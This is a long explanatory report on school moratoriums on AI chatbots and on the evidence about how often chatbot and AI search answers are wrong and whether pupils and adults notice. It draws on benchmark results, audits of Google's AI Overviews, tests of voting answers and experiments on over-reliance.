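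The more practical objection is money. In written testimony to the US Senate's education committee, Mote warned that state requirements without dedicated funding strain district budgets and leave schools "vulnerable and under-supported". Vetting tools, training staff and writing lessons all take paid staff time. A district that adopts the rules without the training in effect has open access.

### Keeping pupils away

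The objection most directly about searching predates the school moratoriums. Shah and Bender (2022) argued in *Situating Search* that a system which removes steps from a search to save the user effort can harm what those steps support, including verification, information literacy and serendipity (finding something useful by chance). A pupil who sorts out the conflicting totals for Saturn's moons learns something about sources as well as moons, and she misses that lesson if a chatbot does the sorting for her.

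Bender (2024) argues in *Information literacy and chatbots as search* that even a chatbot that always gave the right answer would be a terrible way to get information, because being handed "the answer" cuts off "the sense-making that is critical to information literacy". She made this argument when OpenAI and Meta were releasing chatbots that search, and Fairplay cites the piece to support its claim that AI impedes research skills.

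New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, made a similar argument when he announced the moratorium. He said children need to learn to ask better questions and to learn "what it feels like to not know the answer", according to Fortune's *Mamdani to New York City kids no AI until high school* (2026). His ally Brad Lander had compared AI schoolwork to "sending a robot to the gym to exercise for you", in Politico's *Mamdani allies urge him to issue moratorium on AI in schools* (2026). The comparison applies to looking things up only when the search itself is what the pupil is meant to practise. A pupil who needs the number of moons for a model of the solar system may be practising something else, and it would be odd to make her do every search the slow way. The argument is stronger for younger children, partly because a nine-year-old has had little practice at any of these skills.

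#### The child who can't check

The other half of the case is about errors that children cannot detect. Bender argues that a system that is right 95% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will trust it more and be less able to catch its errors. Whether this holds depends on how much people check. Out of 100 answers, the worse system gives 50 wrong ones and the better system gives 5. Even if users of the better system accept all 5 errors, the worse system does less harm only if its users catch more than 45 of the 50. Careful adults might manage that with a tool they know to be bad. Children who lack the background knowledge would presumably catch far fewer, so the more accurate system would leave them with fewer false beliefs. On a simple count of errors, then, Bender's comparison is least convincing for the pupils the moratoriums are mainly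 meant to protect. It may still hold for other kinds of harm, such as a habit of not checking that lasts into adulthood.

The obvious reply to this argument is that children have never been able to check most of what they learn from textbooks, encyclopaedias and teachers. They are protected because an adult chose the book and is responsible for it, and opponents say that nobody does this for a chatbot. Fairplay's signatories point out that companies' user agreements routinely disclaim responsibility for accuracy. They quote the agreement of Edia, a maths tool that is one of the five products New York approved for trials in its high schools. A school that vets a tool is in effect offering to take responsibility for it, though it has far less control over the tool's answers than over the contents of a textbook.

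Taking the chatbot away also doesn't teach anyone to search, which younger children found hard long before chatbots. If the aim is to protect the skill of looking things up, somebody has to teach it in the time a ban frees. The letter reproduced in Class Size Matters' *AI Moratorium Sign On Letter* (2026) asked New York for a pause and made an exception for lessons about the risks of AI. But the city has announced AI literacy lessons only for high schools (Hidalgo, 2026, *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*), so younger pupils will get neither the chatbot nor the lessons.

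#### How long, and up to what age

The opponents disagree about which grades to restrict. Education Week (2026) reported that Bridie Lee, a leader of the Los Angeles parents' group Schools Beyond Screens, told the school board that her group had wanted a moratorium "in all grades". Martina Meijer, who teaches fourth grade in New York and belongs to the coalition there, told Mills Rodrigo that the city was wrong to partly exempt high school pupils, because teenagers are "extremely vulnerable". She was referring to those who use chatbots as a kind of free therapy. Someone concerned mainly about factual errors would tend to relax the rules as pupils learn to check answers. Checking answers doesn't address concerns about mental health, so the two concerns can lead to different age limits. The British minister Paul Waugh also called for restrictions in November, as reported in Tes' *AI chatbots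 should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026).

Most of these campaigners ask for a pause, two years in New York's petition and five in Fairplay's statement. Fairplay would end its pause only if products "demonstrate absolute safety" and are never used for cheating. Students can cheat with almost any source of information, so the conditions, read literally, would make the ban permanent. The signatories would answer that they are applying the precautionary principle, under which whoever wants to introduce a new product must show that it is safe. Anya Meksin of Schools Beyond Screens likewise told Dale that policy should start from scratch with the question "what is the benefit of these tools in education?"

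### Objections that have little to do with accuracy

Much of the opposition rests on concerns other than wrong answers. Fairplay's statement opens by listing six threats: to privacy and autonomy, the development of skills, mental health and safety, teachers' professional role, academic integrity, and the environment. Misinformation comes up only several pages later, as one of six points about the integrity of education. The New York petition, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI* (Haimson), doesn't mention factual errors. It covers learning, bias, mental health, the collection of pupils' data, the electricity and water that data centres use, and public money that could pay for smaller classes.

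Parents in both cities talk the same way. Sandra Martinez Roe, whose child is in fourth grade in Los Angeles, told Education Week that AI was neither regulated nor properly vetted, and that the district should spend its money on nurses, therapists and teaching assistants. "We need humans," she said. In 2023 her district approved a $6.2 million deal for a student chatbot from a little-known start-up, and a year later federal prosecutors charged the company's founder with defrauding investors, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reports.

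Distrust of the companies runs through the New York campaign too. Mamdani told reporters that AI companies exist "to produce a profit" whatever they are making, and promised families that big technology firms would not mine their children's data. At a rally for the moratorium, Edgar Alfonseca of the city's Democratic Socialists objected to public money going to "MAGA-aligned Big Tech companies", according to Class Size Matters' *Parents, teachers, students and advocates rally at City Hall for a moratorium*. A school system could have excellent evidence that its chatbot is accurate and that pupils check its answers, and still face opposition from parents who don't want a technology company in the classroom. Research on search tools can't resolve their objection, because it is about who should have a say in their children's schooling.

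### The factual questions in dispute

Other parts of the disagreement depend on facts. The chatbots' error rate matters most to the case for open access, which gets weaker with every error that reaches an unsupervised pupil. An overall rate isn't enough to judge that case, because a chatbot could be nearly perfect on the boiling point of water and poor on anything that changed last month. Shah and Bender's argument about lost search steps would still apply if chatbots made no errors.

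An error also does less damage if the reader notices it. Bender's comparison of the two systems depends on how many wrong answers people catch, and so does the claim that a child can't check what she doesn't yet know. Tests on adults are a poor guide to how many wrong answers children catch if adults catch more, and so are tests on pupils who know that researchers are testing them.

What pupils learn probably matters more than the chatbot's accuracy. The dispute between Brizard and Clancy over fairness depends on it, as does the mayor's remark about not knowing the answer. Google's paper predicts that a well-designed chatbot will deepen thinking. Fairplay's signatories say that pupils who study with a chatbot do worse in tests, even when the chatbot withholds the answers. Microsoft (2025) reviewed the evidence from schools and found few studies of pupils from kindergarten through high school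 and no long-term data.

Whether supervised use works depends heavily on whether schools can teach pupils to check answers, and from what age. If a short course makes thirteen-year-olds noticeably better at catching errors, the old Los Angeles rule looks sensible. If the effect fades in a month, or if pupils learn to check but don't bother, an adult has to do it, and checking 120 answers in a lesson becomes a serious problem.

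Finally, the views differ on whether a school can enforce its rules. Ross thinks a school can control chatbot use only on its own premises. A supporter of the moratoriums can accept that and still want six hours a day without chatbots, but AI search summaries make even this harder because they can appear in ordinary searches that the school allows. Supervision is also hard to enforce, because a pupil who has to use the approved tool in Guided Learning mode at school can ask another chatbot for the answer at home.

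## How often the answers are wrong

In tests from autumn 2026, the share of wrong chatbot answers ranged from about 2%, for one of Google's models on expert questions, to a third, for Anthropic's Claude on questions about voting. The figures are compatible because the testers asked different kinds of question and defined errors differently, and only some let the chatbot search the web. None of them used questions written by schoolchildren, so applying the results to a classroom takes some judgement.

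### Guessing when the model doesn't know

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests how well they answer factual questions without looking anything up (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Software collected facts from authoritative publications on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and engineering, and turned them into questions with one short answer that only an expert would be likely to know. One question is about the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place. The instructions say to answer only when confident, because giving no answer is better than being wrong. A second model marks the answers. For coal coke, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect, while a reply that admits uncertainty counts as not attempted.

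From these marks the company calculates what it calls a hallucination rate, although "guess rate" would describe it better. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula:

guess rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. It was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at their maximum effort setting, which allows the most computation before answering, and the Google models ran at "high".

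It would be easy to read the first figure as meaning that Astra gets 59% of questions wrong. The share of all questions that a model gets wrong also depends on how many it gets right:

wrong share = (1 − accuracy) × guess rate

Suppose that two models both answer 60% of the questions correctly. If the first has a guess rate of 59%, it answers 23.6% of all questions wrongly (0.4 × 0.59). If the second has a guess rate of 4%, it answers 1.6% wrongly. The first therefore gives nearly fifteen times as many wrong answers. Errors make up a larger share of the answers a pupil could copy, because the models decline some questions. Leaving partially correct answers aside, 28% of the first model's answers would be wrong, compared with under 3% of the second's.

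The models differ in how many questions they answer correctly. The table uses the October results. The accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 is calculated from its net score of 48, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

| Model | Correct | Guess rate | Wrong, of all questions | Partly correct or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | about 17% |
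| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% | about 37% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% | about 50% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gives the most correct answers and by far the most wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. An expert who will recognise a bad guess may prefer Claude, but a pupil who won't is probably better off with one of the Gemini models, provided that she looks elsewhere when it doesn't give an answer. She may not have had that choice, because in late October Google was offering Carbon only to selected users.

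Models have improved a great deal on this test. In November 2025 Jackson and colleagues reported an accuracy of 39% and a guess rate of 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5, so it got about 49% of all the questions wrong. The old and new figures aren't strictly comparable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) has since removed questions that had become too easy. But that lowered most models' scores, so it can't explain why the newer models do better.

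The same change makes the test a poor guide to schoolwork. It removed the questions that nearly every model answers correctly, and much of the school curriculum must be in that category. All four models would presumably do much better on ordinary school facts than they did on this test. However, the test also instructed the models to abstain rather than make a mistake. Pupils don't normally do that, so in this respect the test understates how often they would get wrong answers. The test also hardly covers outdated answers, since fewer than 2% of the questions in the original set concerned facts first published in 2025.

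### When the software searches first

At the request of *The New York Times*, the AI start-up Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches and checked the accuracy of the AI Overviews, Google's AI-written summaries, that appeared. The searches came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions with known answers. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the *Times* article as reprinted by the Miami Herald, reports that 85% of the summaries were accurate in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3.

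Retrieval seems to account for much of that accuracy. When Google tested Gemini 3 on its own, the model gave incorrect information 28% of the time, about three times the error rate of the Overviews. The two tests may not have used the same questions, but Oumi points out that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on Google's corrected version.

Google called the study seriously flawed because SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't reflect what people search for. The complaint about mistakes is fair. If the answer key is wrong, a correct summary counts as an error, so the true error rate could be somewhat below 9%. On the other hand, Oumi checked only the fact that the question asked for, so a summary with the right date followed by a false sentence counted as accurate. The complaint about realism is weaker for schools than elsewhere. One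 of the questions was when Bob Marley's home became a museum, which a twelve-year-old might need to know for a project.

This objection does weaken the article's most quoted claim, that Google provides tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. That number comes from applying the error rate to all of Google's five trillion searches a year. Many searches are much easier than SimpleQA questions, and some produce no summary. Oumi's software had to repeat some of its searches for this reason.

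An answer to a health question can be accurate and still leave out something the reader needs. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of AI Overviews on medical questions, cites an audit which found that the vast majority of summaries about pregnancy and baby care omitted basic medical safeguards. Checking only whether each sentence is true would miss these omissions. The study itself uses criteria written by physicians, which cover completeness as well as accuracy.

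### Links that don't support the answer

AI Overviews became more accurate, but their links became less useful for checking them. In Oumi's test, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% in October to 56% in February, the Miami Herald reports. By Oumi's count, only 39% of the February summaries were both correct and fully supported. Telling pupils to click on the link is good advice, but on these figures many who do so will find that the page doesn't support everything in the summary.

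The share of unsupported claims depends on how researchers count them. Oumi found that sources failed to support 33% of individual claims. *Does the Citation Matter?* cites a study of non-medical searches that found only 11% unsupported. Some of the gap may come from how much of each page the checkers read. Oumi compared each summary with the specific passages it linked to, and acknowledges that Google's model may have used other text from the same pages. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), the checking software worked from the reference text, with the linked passage as an extra clue.

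Even if only 11% of claims lack support, most summaries could contain at least one unsupported claim, because each summary makes many claims. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* covers 98,020 claims from 7,491 summaries, or about thirteen per summary. If each claim independently had an 11% chance of lacking support, only about 22% of thirteen-claim summaries would be fully supported. Unsupported claims probably cluster in the worse summaries, so the real share of fully supported summaries is probably higher, but it could still be below half.

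Other language models do nearly all of this checking, since nobody can read 98,020 claims by hand. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* estimates its checker's accuracy at 95.6%, based on how often it agreed with human annotators. Even at that accuracy, roughly 4,300 labels would be wrong. That error rate hardly affects a finding that a third of claims lack support, but it could badly distort a finding that 1% of claims contradict their source.

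Two older studies looked at news, where wrong links were even more common. In March 2025, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center published *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. They gave eight chatbots with web search an extract from a news article and asked for its headline, publisher, date and web address. More than 60% of the replies were incorrect. This is an unusual task, and a chatbot that fails at it may still summarize the news well. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in which journalists from 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major accuracy problems in 20%. Headlines mostly used the 45% figure, but the 20% is closer to what a teacher means by a wrong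 answer. Both studies tested products that have since been replaced, and current rates are probably lower.

### Questions about voting

Voting information is a useful test case for schools because it is factual, local and, like much of what pupils look up for civics lessons, changes often. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a non-profit called Innovating for the Public Good had seven AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, tested on real voters' questions. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises reporting by the US broadcaster NPR, reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline.

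Error rates varied widely among the seven tools. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. If all seven received the same number of questions, the overall average implies an error rate of about 7% for the other four. In one case Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, so anyone relying on them could have registered too late.

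Anthropic disputed the result, objecting that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. McQue (2026) reported the objection for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The non-profit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface. Pupils use the web or app version, so if Anthropic is right, the figure of one in three is too high for them. The non-profit's reply answers the objection only if its web test was large enough to show a difference, but the comparable results make it unlikely that the developer interface caused most of the errors.

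The same argument came up in 2024, when *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* from Proof News reported that expert testers had rated about half of several models' answers to election questions inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 answered that Californians could vote by text message and described a nonexistent service called "Vote by Text". Writing in the Las Vegas Sun, the testers acknowledged that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as public chatbots, and Meta said that Llama 2 was a model for developers. The fall from about half to 14% is large enough that some of it must be real progress, but it is hard to say how much because the questions, the tools and the people marking the answers all changed.

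A single percentage also doesn't show how answers vary between users. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu reports on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project whose researchers said it was too early for firm conclusions about accuracy. The Miami Herald notes that Google's summaries can change from right to wrong when someone repeats a search seconds later. Asking each question once gives a reasonable average over thousands of questions, but shows little about how reliable any one answer is.

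### Why the figures don't fit on one scale

These percentages can't be compared with one another because they measure different things. The 59% for guessing is a share of the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, and the 33% for unsupported claims is a share of claims. The figures for news (45%), voting (14%) and search summaries (9%) are all shares of answers, but the criteria for failure differed.

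Converting all the results to "wrong answers per hundred questions" wouldn't make the tests comparable. GPT-6.2 Astra has a higher guess rate than Claude Opus 5.5 in the Artificial Analysis test, yet ChatGPT made far fewer errors than Claude in the voting test. The versions tested may have differed, but there is also no reason to expect both tests to rank the chatbots in the same order. The Artificial Analysis test measures what a model has learned and whether it declines to answer questions beyond that, while accuracy on voting questions depends heavily on whether the software runs a search and which page it finds. A school choosing a chatbot for looking things up would learn more from tests with web search turned on, since that is how pupils will mostly use it.

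The 9% error rate from the AI Overviews test is probably the most relevant starting point for single-fact questions put to a current tool that searches the web. School questions are often easier than those in SimpleQA, which should lower the rate, but pupils also word their questions less carefully, which should raise it.

### Which questions are riskier

AI answers can be wrong about recent events. In late 2025, a Toronto data analyst saw a news story about the death of the wrestler Hulk Hogan and asked Google when it had happened. The AI Overview replied that there were "no credible reports" that Hogan was dead. Google listed a newspaper article about his death directly below that answer.

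Answers can get exact details wrong even when the event is old. Google's summary gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986, the fifth anniversary of his death. Of the three pages the summary linked to, one didn't give the date, one was inexact, and the third, from Wikipedia, gave both years. A pupil who asked what the museum contains, or who Marley was, would have been much less likely to get a wrong answer, because many pages agree about that.

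Errors also occur with long lists, as with NASA's table of moons. When Oumi's software submitted a question about the year in which the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the AI Overview linked to the organisation's own website, which lists Ma among its 165 members, but its summary included the false claim that there was no record of his induction. Teachers might warn pupils in particular about answers that claim there is no record of something, because they sound like the result of a thorough search when the model may only have missed a line.

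When few people have written about a subject, a chatbot's answer can depend on a single page. The BBC podcaster Thomas Germain published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating contest in South Dakota, in which he ranked first among technology journalists. A day later, Google's summary repeated this as fact, according to the Miami Herald. Google says that such searches are unrealistic and that its systems block most spam. But many pupils have to write about their own village, a local factory or a great-grandfather's regiment, and there may be only one page about those too. A chatbot can repeat a mistake from that page even if the writer made it honestly.

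The way children ask questions adds a risk that none of these tests measured. The software used by Jackson and colleagues rewrote vague questions and discarded any it couldn't repair. For example, it turned "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" into a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. A pupil's question goes to the chatbot as she typed it, often without the detail needed to make it clear. The chatbot may then accurately answer a different question from the one she meant, which no accuracy test would count as an error.

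There is also little evidence on languages other than English. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes the company's main set of tests as primarily in English, and the voting test concerned American elections. The main exception is the European Broadcasting Union's study, which found serious problems in all 14 languages it covered. But it looked only at news, so it can't confirm many young Europeans' impression that chatbots make more mistakes about schoolwork in their own language.

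Much of what pupils look up carries less risk of error than any of the cases above. The boiling point of water, the causes of the First World War and the plot of *Macbeth* appear on thousands of pages that broadly agree, and they don't change. No test gives an error rate for such questions, partly because testers drop them once the models stop getting them wrong.

### Compared with an ordinary search

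Ordinary web search has no error rate in the same sense, because it returns a list of links rather than one answer. A fair comparison would give the same questions to people using links and people using a chatbot, then mark what each group wrote down, though the scores would depend on the people as well as the tool.

In the failures the *Times* article describes, anyone who opened the newspaper story about Hogan or the list of musicians would have got the right answer. The Marley question would have been harder, since one of the linked pages contradicted itself. Journalists picked these cases because the summary had failed, so the cases can't show how often links do better. A random sample would also include searches where the top link is wrong or outdated and the summary, which draws on several pages, is right.

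### What an error rate means for a class

Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of a class's questions wrong, which is a guess at the error rate for easier school questions, not a measured figure. If 30 pupils ask ten different questions each, 15 of the 300 answers will be wrong on average. Each pupil has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting ten correct answers, so about 12 of the 30 would get at least one wrong answer. At the 9% error rate found for AI Overviews, 27 answers would be wrong on average, and each pupil's chance of getting at least one wrong answer would rise from 40% to 61%.

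Errors are more common on some topics than others, but these calculations treat them as random. A class working on the plot of *Macbeth* might see none, while one working on this year's election might see dozens.

The pattern changes again if all thirty pupils ask the same question. With the same 5% error rate, the average is still one and a half wrong answers. If the errors are independent, there is a 79% chance that at least one pupil gets a wrong answer, which the class can find by comparing screens. If the error comes from an outdated page that the software finds every time, there is a 5% chance that all thirty pupils get the wrong answer, and otherwise they all get the right one. When they are all wrong, every screen shows 146 moons, and comparing them only makes the number look more certain.

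## Whether students and teachers notice the errors

A wrong answer does little harm to a pupil who spots it and looks elsewhere. What matters for a class is how many wrong answers its pupils accept:

wrong answers accepted = error rate × (1 − share caught)

At the 9% error rate from the AI Overviews test, a class that catches no errors accepts nine wrong answers in every hundred. A class that catches two-thirds of the errors accepts three, the same number it would accept from a tool with a 3% error rate if it never checked the answers.

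Measuring what share of errors people notice is harder than measuring how often chatbots make them, because researchers have to show people wrong answers and watch how they respond. Most researchers have tested adults, often with models from 2023 or 2024. Using older models matters less here than in tests of error rates, because these experiments study how people react to wrong answers. But newer models' mistakes are presumably harder to spot.

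### How many errors pupils catch

The clearest figure for school students comes from Puppart and Aru (2025), *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They gave 36 Estonian students aged 18 and 19 eight maths puzzles written for 7th and 8th graders, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Four of the solutions contained errors that a critical reader could detect. The students accepted these wrong solutions 52.1% of the time, and only two students rejected all four.

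Students who rejected a wrong solution chose from a list of other answers, and about two-thirds of those choices were also wrong. Only 15% of the attempts at these four puzzles ended with the correct answer.

The students also rejected 28.5% of the correct solutions. Those who spent longer on the wrong solutions accepted fewer of them, but those who spent longer on the correct solutions also rejected more of them. Students who took longer seem to have been more suspicious in general, but not necessarily better at telling good answers from bad.

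If pupils behaved like this with a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time, they would accept about 2.6 wrong answers and reject 27 correct ones in every 100 answers. Real pupils would probably reject far fewer correct answers, because these students were seeing a wrong solution half the time and had good reason to be wary. Real pupils would probably also catch fewer errors, because a student can test a puzzle's solution by working through it but can't work out a fact such as how many moons Saturn has.

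Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Understanding*, studied 63 younger pupils, French 14- and 15-year-olds, who used ChatGPT on six science problems and rated every answer it gave. The pupils gave a middle or top rating to 71.4% of the answers that the researchers considered poor, meaning vague or shallow rather than false, and to 75.9% of the good ones. The middle rating was also for general or incomplete answers, so a pupil who gave it to a vague answer had judged it fairly. The 71.4% therefore overstates how often poor answers misled the pupils, but the small gap between the two figures suggests that they could hardly tell good answers from poor ones.

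When the pupils correctly rated an answer as unsatisfactory, they asked a follow-up question only 31.8% of the time. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) found a similarly low follow-up rate after vague prompts among untrained pupils aged 13 to 15, and about twice that rate among pupils who had attended a workshop.

Surveys can't replace such tests because they record what students say about their own ability, not how many errors they catch. In an Oxford University Press survey of 13- to 18-year-olds, reported by TechRound, 47% felt confident about spotting misinformation created by AI, while 32% said they couldn't tell whether AI content was true. In the French study, pupils who were more confident that they already knew the subject were worse at judging the answers. None of these studies included children under 13, the group the school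 moratoriums are mainly meant to protect.

### One answer with nothing beside it

People who search the web for the number of Saturn's moons often see several totals, which gives them a reason to doubt any one of them, but a chatbot usually gives only one. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference this makes by asking 90 US adults to choose between pairs of cars. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length, so every question had a correct answer. Some participants used ordinary web search, and the others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered in sentences without links.

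The two groups did about equally well on the first four pairs, with 92% correct for web search and 95% for the model. The model's users took about half as long, 1.6 minutes per question compared with 3.4. The researchers had chosen the fifth pair because the model tended to get it wrong. For one car, it gave the cargo space with the rear seats up, when the question was about the space with the seats folded down. On this pair, 93% of web searchers chose correctly, compared with 47% of the model's users.

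The 47% overstates how well users caught errors. Of the 51 people using the model, 27 received wrong information, and none of them caught it: all 27 chose the wrong car. The other 24 received correct information, mostly because they had worded the question differently or split it into several searches, and they all chose the right car. Most of the people who went wrong after a single search had pasted in the question unchanged.

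Afterwards, both groups rated their results about equally reliable, and the model's users rated their overall experience much higher (4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.1). A school that asked its pupils about a chatbot's performance could get equally positive answers from pupils the chatbot had misled.

Krupp, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Unreflected Acceptance*, found a similar pattern among 39 university students, most of them studying physics or another technical subject. They had half an hour for four problems adapted from the International Physics Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Twenty-seven used ChatGPT and twelve used Google. The ChatGPT users pasted in the problem unchanged 42% of the time, compared with 4% for the Google users. Search engines work better with a few well-chosen words, so people have to think about the problem before searching.

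The ChatGPT users could rate each answer as good, neutral or bad, and two physicists marked the same answers. Krupp and colleagues report that the students believed 57% of the wrong answers. That figure seems to leave out neutral ratings, and including them lowers it to about 40%. Even 40% is high for people with this much training. Both groups scored badly, but the Google users averaged slightly higher, with 1.8 points out of 12 compared with 1.0 for the ChatGPT users.

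The comparison with Google is the weakest part of the study. The search group was small, and most of its members took part online, whereas the ChatGPT users came in person. The researchers had also picked problems that ChatGPT couldn't solve directly. A student who pasted one into a current model would often get full marks.

### Fluent explanations and missing knowledge

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers, and those reasons make even wrong answers more convincing. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, showed 308 US adults eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers and a ready-made reply from an invented chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Participants agreed with 78% of the wrong answers when Theta gave no reasons, and with 83% when it did.

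These percentages are too high to use as estimates for everyday questions. The researchers chose questions because most people get them wrong, and participants agreed with Theta's wrong answers more often than with its correct ones. Many probably already believed the wrong answer. The difference the explanation made is more useful.

Readers can also catch an error by reading the explanation closely. Theta answered yes when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Three of the wrong answers contained contradictions like this. Participants still agreed with them 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations, so some people evidently noticed the contradictions.

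Most errors contain no obvious contradiction, so readers need to know the subject to spot them. Stanford University researchers, writing in Education Week, asked a chatbot about the Battle of Lexington, which began the American Revolution. It answered that an unknown British soldier had fired first and that two or three British soldiers had died. Nobody knows who fired first, and no British soldier was killed. Both claims are plausible to a pupil who doesn't already know about the battle.

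Knowledge helps less than one might hope, as Krupp and colleagues' study of physics students shows. Feeling knowledgeable may even make students less likely to notice errors, since those who expect to recognise a mistake have less reason to look for one. That would fit the French pupils' results, though those pupils rated their own knowledge on a three-point scale, which is a poor measure of what they know.

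### Links taken as proof

People may treat the links under an answer as evidence that somebody has checked it. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this in spring 2024 on 4,927 adults broadly representative of the US population. They collected Google's AI-written answers to nine questions, such as whether more gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines, and varied only how they presented the text. One group saw it as an ordinary search result and was told that AI had not written it. Another saw it as a plain AI answer, and four more saw the AI answer with something added.

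Participants rated each answer on a seven-point scale for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged the five ratings into a trust score. Participants also said how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend. The table gives the change in each score compared with the plain AI answer.

| Presentation | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
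| Ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| AI answer with links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| AI answer with doubtful passages highlighted | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| AI answer with the share of users who found it helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| AI answer with an explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |

On average, people trusted AI search less than ordinary search, as Li and Aral's summary says, but only by 0.04 points. That gap may be due to chance, because differences at least as large appeared 27% of the time when the researchers randomly reshuffled participants among the groups. The evidence for a gap in willingness to share was stronger. The experiment doesn't show that Americans are wary enough of AI answers to protect themselves from the errors.

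Links raised trust by a little more, and the effect remained after the same reshuffling. In some answers, Li and Aral replaced one link with a dead address or an irrelevant page. Trust fell by only 0.02, too little to distinguish from no change, even though participants had learned at the start that they might see made-up information. The experiment shows only that people overlook a single bad link in an answer, and they might have noticed if every link had failed.

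Other cues changed trust even more. The researchers drew the "share of users who found it helpful" at random. People who saw a low number trusted the answer 0.21 points less than people who saw a high one, more than twice the effect of adding links. Unanimous praise from classmates is a similar signal, and about as poor a guide to whether a chatbot's answers are correct.

Two of Google's real answers contained errors that Li and Aral hadn't planned. The answer about fighting inflation recommended higher government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about deflation. The answer about vaccines gave too narrow an age range for a booster. But people trusted the answer about gun control least. Their ratings probably depended more on how controversial the subject was than on whether the answer was correct.

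#### Do links help anyone who opens them?

Kim and colleagues' results are more encouraging. When Theta gave no explanation, adding links reduced agreement with its wrong answers from 78% to 68% and increased agreement with its correct ones from 67% to 73%. This doesn't contradict Li and Aral, who asked how far people trusted an answer, whereas Kim and colleagues also recorded which answer people chose. The links also made Kim and colleagues' participants more confident in their final answers to the questions Theta got wrong, from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale.

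The improvement depended on people opening good links, and most didn't open any. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link, and only 45 did so every time they could. Although the links were mostly accurate and relevant, participants who opened one when Theta was wrong still gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People chose for themselves whether to click, so some of the difference may be because more careful people clicked more. Pupils would often have worse links, since in the February test of AI Overviews, more than half of the correct summaries had links that didn't fully support them.

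### Ordinary web pages are the baseline

Students were poor judges of websites before chatbots existed, so chatbots are not solely to blame when students miss errors. In a national study of 3,446 American high school students, published in 2021, Stanford researchers found that students placed "extraordinary trust" in information because of a website's superficial features. Students probably also trust a chatbot's answer because it is fluent and has links beneath it.

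A chatbot takes away some of the clues a careful reader uses. In the experiment by Mayerhofer and colleagues, 22 adults had web search and a chatbot side by side. Fourteen paid attention to where an article came from, and some rejected pages because they were old. They could do neither with the chatbot's replies, which had no source or date. Nobody asked the chatbot to name its sources, though one participant asked which studies supported its claim and ended up with the right answer.

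Each participant answered four yes-or-no health questions before and after searching, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7:

| Question | Correct before | Correct after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do sealants prevent tooth decay? | 77% | 100% | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Does melatonin help with jet lag? | 55% | 95% | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| Do antioxidants help female subfertility? | 64% | 36% | 1.4 | 5.0 |
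| Does traction help lower back pain? | 59% | 14% | 2.1 | 5.5 |

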